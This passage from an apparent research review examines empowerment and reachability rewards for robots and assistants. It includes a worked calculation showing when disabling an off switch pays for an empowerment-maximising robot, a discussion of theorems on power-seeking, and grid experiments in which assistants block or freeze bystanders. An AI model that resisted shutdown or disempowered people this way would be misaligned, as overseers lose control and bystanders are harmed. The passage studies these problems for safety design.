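Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is a state to compare it with, and $R(s;x)$ is the reachability of state $x$ from $s$, between 0 and 1. Suppose there are four states, and the agent could have reached states 1, 2 and 3 by doing nothing, but after its action it can reach 1, 2 and 4. Its empowerment is 1.58 bits in both cases, but the penalty for losing access to state 3 is 0.25. This measure, called relative reachability, would also penalise blocking the doorway if each state's description included the person's position, because the states with the person in the hall would become unreachable.

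Krakovna and colleagues also object to maximising empowerment. It would discourage the agent from taking irreversible actions, but it would also encourage the agent to stop other people from taking them, for example by removing the sushi from the belt before the customer can eat it. They did not test this with empowerment, but in their grid tests relative reachability led to the same interference when $s'$ was the starting state. When $s'$ was the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, the agent left the sushi alone.

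These results, averaged over 20 seeds, show each penalty at its best because the researchers chose its weight for each grid using a hidden performance score. A designer would rarely have such a score outside a test. The exact calculation also compares all pairs of states, so it is impractical for anything more complex than a small grid.

### Reasons to gain and keep control

Crashing and being switched off both take away an agent's options. Zhao and colleagues' agent maximises the total empowerment it collects along its path. A reward meant to keep a robot from breaking down can therefore also give it a reason to stop people from switching it off.

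Suppose a robot has 2 bits of empowerment at every step, the discount factor is 0.99, and at each step there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good. Its expected discounted total is

$$\frac{2}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 100.5 \text{ bits}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{2}{1-0.99} = 200 \text{ bits}$$

if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch pays off even if the robot must first spend ten steps with no empowerment and the same risk of a shutdown, because the total is then still about 164 bits.

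This conclusion assumes that the reward treats a switched-off robot as having no options. It also assumes that the robot has an action that affects the switch, learns what that action does, and maximises reward well enough to find the plan. Finally, the rest of the reward must not outweigh the gain from disabling the switch. With an empowerment weight of 0.01, for example, a penalty of 1 point for disabling the switch would be just enough to prevent it, ignoring the task reward.

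The simulation by Salge and Polani includes a milder version of the problem. A safety mechanism stops the robot whenever it comes within a set distance of the person. The robot's empowerment is zero within that distance, so maximising it would keep the robot away from the person. They also describe a 2016 video game in which a companion character driven by its own empowerment avoided standing where the player could shoot it. The game's designers reduced this tendency by building into the companion's model the assumption that the player would not kill it.

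A more general argument covers ordinary task rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments where the agent can be shut down have these symmetries. For example, suppose an agent can end up in any of four final states, one of which is "off", and each state's reward is drawn at random from the same distribution. "Off" is then the best final state only a quarter of the time.

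The theorem concerns optimal policies, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that "tend to" means an action is optimal for most reward functions. So a designer's actual reward may be an exception, and a trained policy may be far from optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a 2023 argument by Krakovna and Kramar that extends the conclusion to goals learned in training, but also a general caution against drawing conclusions about trained policies from optimal ones. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they suggest this "without extended argument".

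The objection applies more directly to empowerment, which rewards having options, so it does not need a theorem about most reward functions. It still depends on assumptions about the robot's abilities. A pendulum cannot reach its off switch, and a robot with a horizon of half a second may never learn that the switch matters.

Penalties for side effects may not solve the problem. Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in a grid where an off switch would end the episode before the agent reached the goal, unless the agent disabled it. The agent disabled the switch when the relative reachability penalty covered only losses in reachability compared with doing nothing. It left the switch alone when the penalty also covered gains, but such a penalty can discourage useful changes too.

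### Counting the person's options

Salge and Polani propose that a robot should take three kinds of empowerment into account:

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | The robot keeps itself working |
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | The robot protects the person and stays out of the way |
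| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | The robot stays where the person can influence it |

They present the three as a counterpart to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. Their version does not require the robot to understand words such as "harm". In the doorway example, blocking the doorway lowers human empowerment by 1.17 bits, so a robot that gave human empowerment enough weight would leave the doorway clear.

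In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so the person can pass. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. The robot has a reason to block the beam only when the person is close enough to cross within the horizon.

Transfer empowerment partly addresses the worry about the off switch. It is higher around the edge of the shutdown circle, where the person can stop the robot or let it continue by moving a little. The robot's own empowerment begins to fall in the same place. Salge and Polani describe control over a shared part of the world as a limited resource, so one party can gain control only if the other loses some.

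Whether transfer empowerment protects the switch depends on its weight. Suppose the switch in the earlier calculation gives the person 1 bit of transfer empowerment per step while the robot is running, and that the robot receives this amount times a weight $w$. Keeping the switch is better when

$$\frac{2 + w}{0.0199} > 200 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > 1.98$$

Each bit of the person's influence on the robot would therefore have to count about twice as much as each bit of the robot's empowerment.

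Salge and Polani do not settle how to weight the three. A strict ranking with human empowerment first would leave almost no role for the other two. They suggest that both might emerge by themselves if the robot maximised human empowerment over a long enough horizon, since a working robot can help people later. But such a robot could also have a reason to resist being shut down, supposedly for the person's benefit, so the original problem could return.

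The two kinds of safety can also conflict during normal operation. The game companion would not follow the player through a narrow corridor when it maximised only its own empowerment, but it did after the designers added companion-to-player transfer empowerment. When enemies threatened both characters, a companion with a combined objective saved itself first and let the player take minor damage. This may have been the better choice, because the companion could then remove the threat to the player.

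Salge and Polani also describe a physical robot from 2013 that followed a person while using a map of its own empowerment to avoid walls and narrow passages. This shows that empowerment can guide a real machine, but the robot was protecting its own options. Their examples of human empowerment come from simulations and games. To protect human empowerment, a physical robot would also need to detect people and model what they can do and sense.

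### Assistants that raise a person's empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested human empowerment as a training reward, using

$$r = r_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

where $c$ is the weight and the original reward covers anything unrelated to the person's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions. The aim is to help people without guessing what they want.

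In the grid world, heavy blocks trap a simulated person, and an assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the person's goal. The comparison method, goal inference, estimates the goal from the person's movements. Each figure in the table comes from 100 trials, and the average number of steps excludes failed trials.

| Assistant | Success from a corner | Success from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
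| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51 steps) | 55% (3.30 steps) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35 steps) | 50% (2.27 steps) |
| Human empowerment | 100% (5.24 steps) | 100% (4.80 steps) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. Maximising human empowerment avoided this failure but was slower, so it makes most sense when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

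Du and colleagues also tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft at a marked site. A trained copilot could override the player's commands but could not see the site. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so the researchers instead used the spread of final positions in ten random simulated flights. Each person played 50 rounds with this reward and 50 without it, in varying order. On average, players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the reward, compared with 17% without it.

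This is good evidence that the method can help real people with a hard control task, but weaker evidence about safety, because an unsuccessful round could end in a crash, a timeout or a flight off the screen. Players also rated their control over the craft higher (4.7 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

The weight again made a large difference. When it was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing. A reward meant to increase a person's control can therefore reduce it, at least when the program uses a rough substitute for empowerment.

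### Helping one person at another's expense

Later methods made human empowerment and similar measures easier to calculate. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used the number of choices open to another agent, and Myers and colleagues (2024) developed an approximation for larger environments. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that this work mostly involved one assistant and one person, or treated everyone else as an opponent.

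The doorway example shows how an assistant that helps one person can reduce another's empowerment. Suppose the assistant serves a user far out in the hall, while a bystander is in the room. The box takes up one of the 25 cells that the user could otherwise reach in three steps. Moving it into the doorway raises the user's empowerment by 0.06 bits and lowers the bystander's by 1.17 bits. An assistant that counts only the user's empowerment would block the doorway. If it also counted the bystander's, with a weight above about 0.05, it would leave the doorway clear.

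Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied this problem in 400 randomly generated 5-by-5 grids, 100 for each of four types of assistant. They measured empowerment as the information between a person's actions and the state three steps later but, unlike the 2005 definition, did not maximise it over the choice of actions. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

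| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In some grids, the assistant stood on the bystander's goal, or created a bottleneck and stood in it. When it could freeze people, it froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues suggest that an assistant inferring the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant that maximises empowerment has less reason to stop the bystander, because its calculations already treat the bystander's moves as random.

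The paper's rates count any decrease, however small, so an assistant that affects the bystander only by chance could score around 50%. The gap between 27% and 96% on the same layouts is much stronger evidence than either rate alone that the objective matters.

Using a random assistant as the baseline also affects the result. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. This counted as a loss because a random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident. It would not have counted as a loss if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

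Yang, Cakmak and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. They used 110 other layouts. An assistant serving only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's task reward. Someone therefore still has to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment. With more bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions are available to each of them.

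### Boundaries that protect other people

Barrier penalties protect other people only where a designer has set limits for that purpose. The Go1's joint-angle limits protect the robot itself, and it could stay within all of them while pinning somebody against a wall. A designer could add a penalty for coming within half a metre of a person, but the robot could still block the doorway while the person is across the hall.

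A penalty for leaving boxes in that doorway would solve this problem, but the designer would have to think of it first and add one for every other exit. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about hand-set safe regions, which tend to suit one task and need a lot of human input. They also argue that intrinsic motivation, including the intrinsic fear method, can keep an agent from getting trapped or damaged without discouraging it from damaging its surroundings. Intrinsic fear could cover harm to others only if someone labelled that harm as a catastrophe.

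When the danger is known, a boundary is much simpler to use than human empowerment. To keep half a metre away from a person, an agent only has to measure the distance accurately, but to calculate human empowerment, it needs a model of everything the person might do in the next few steps.
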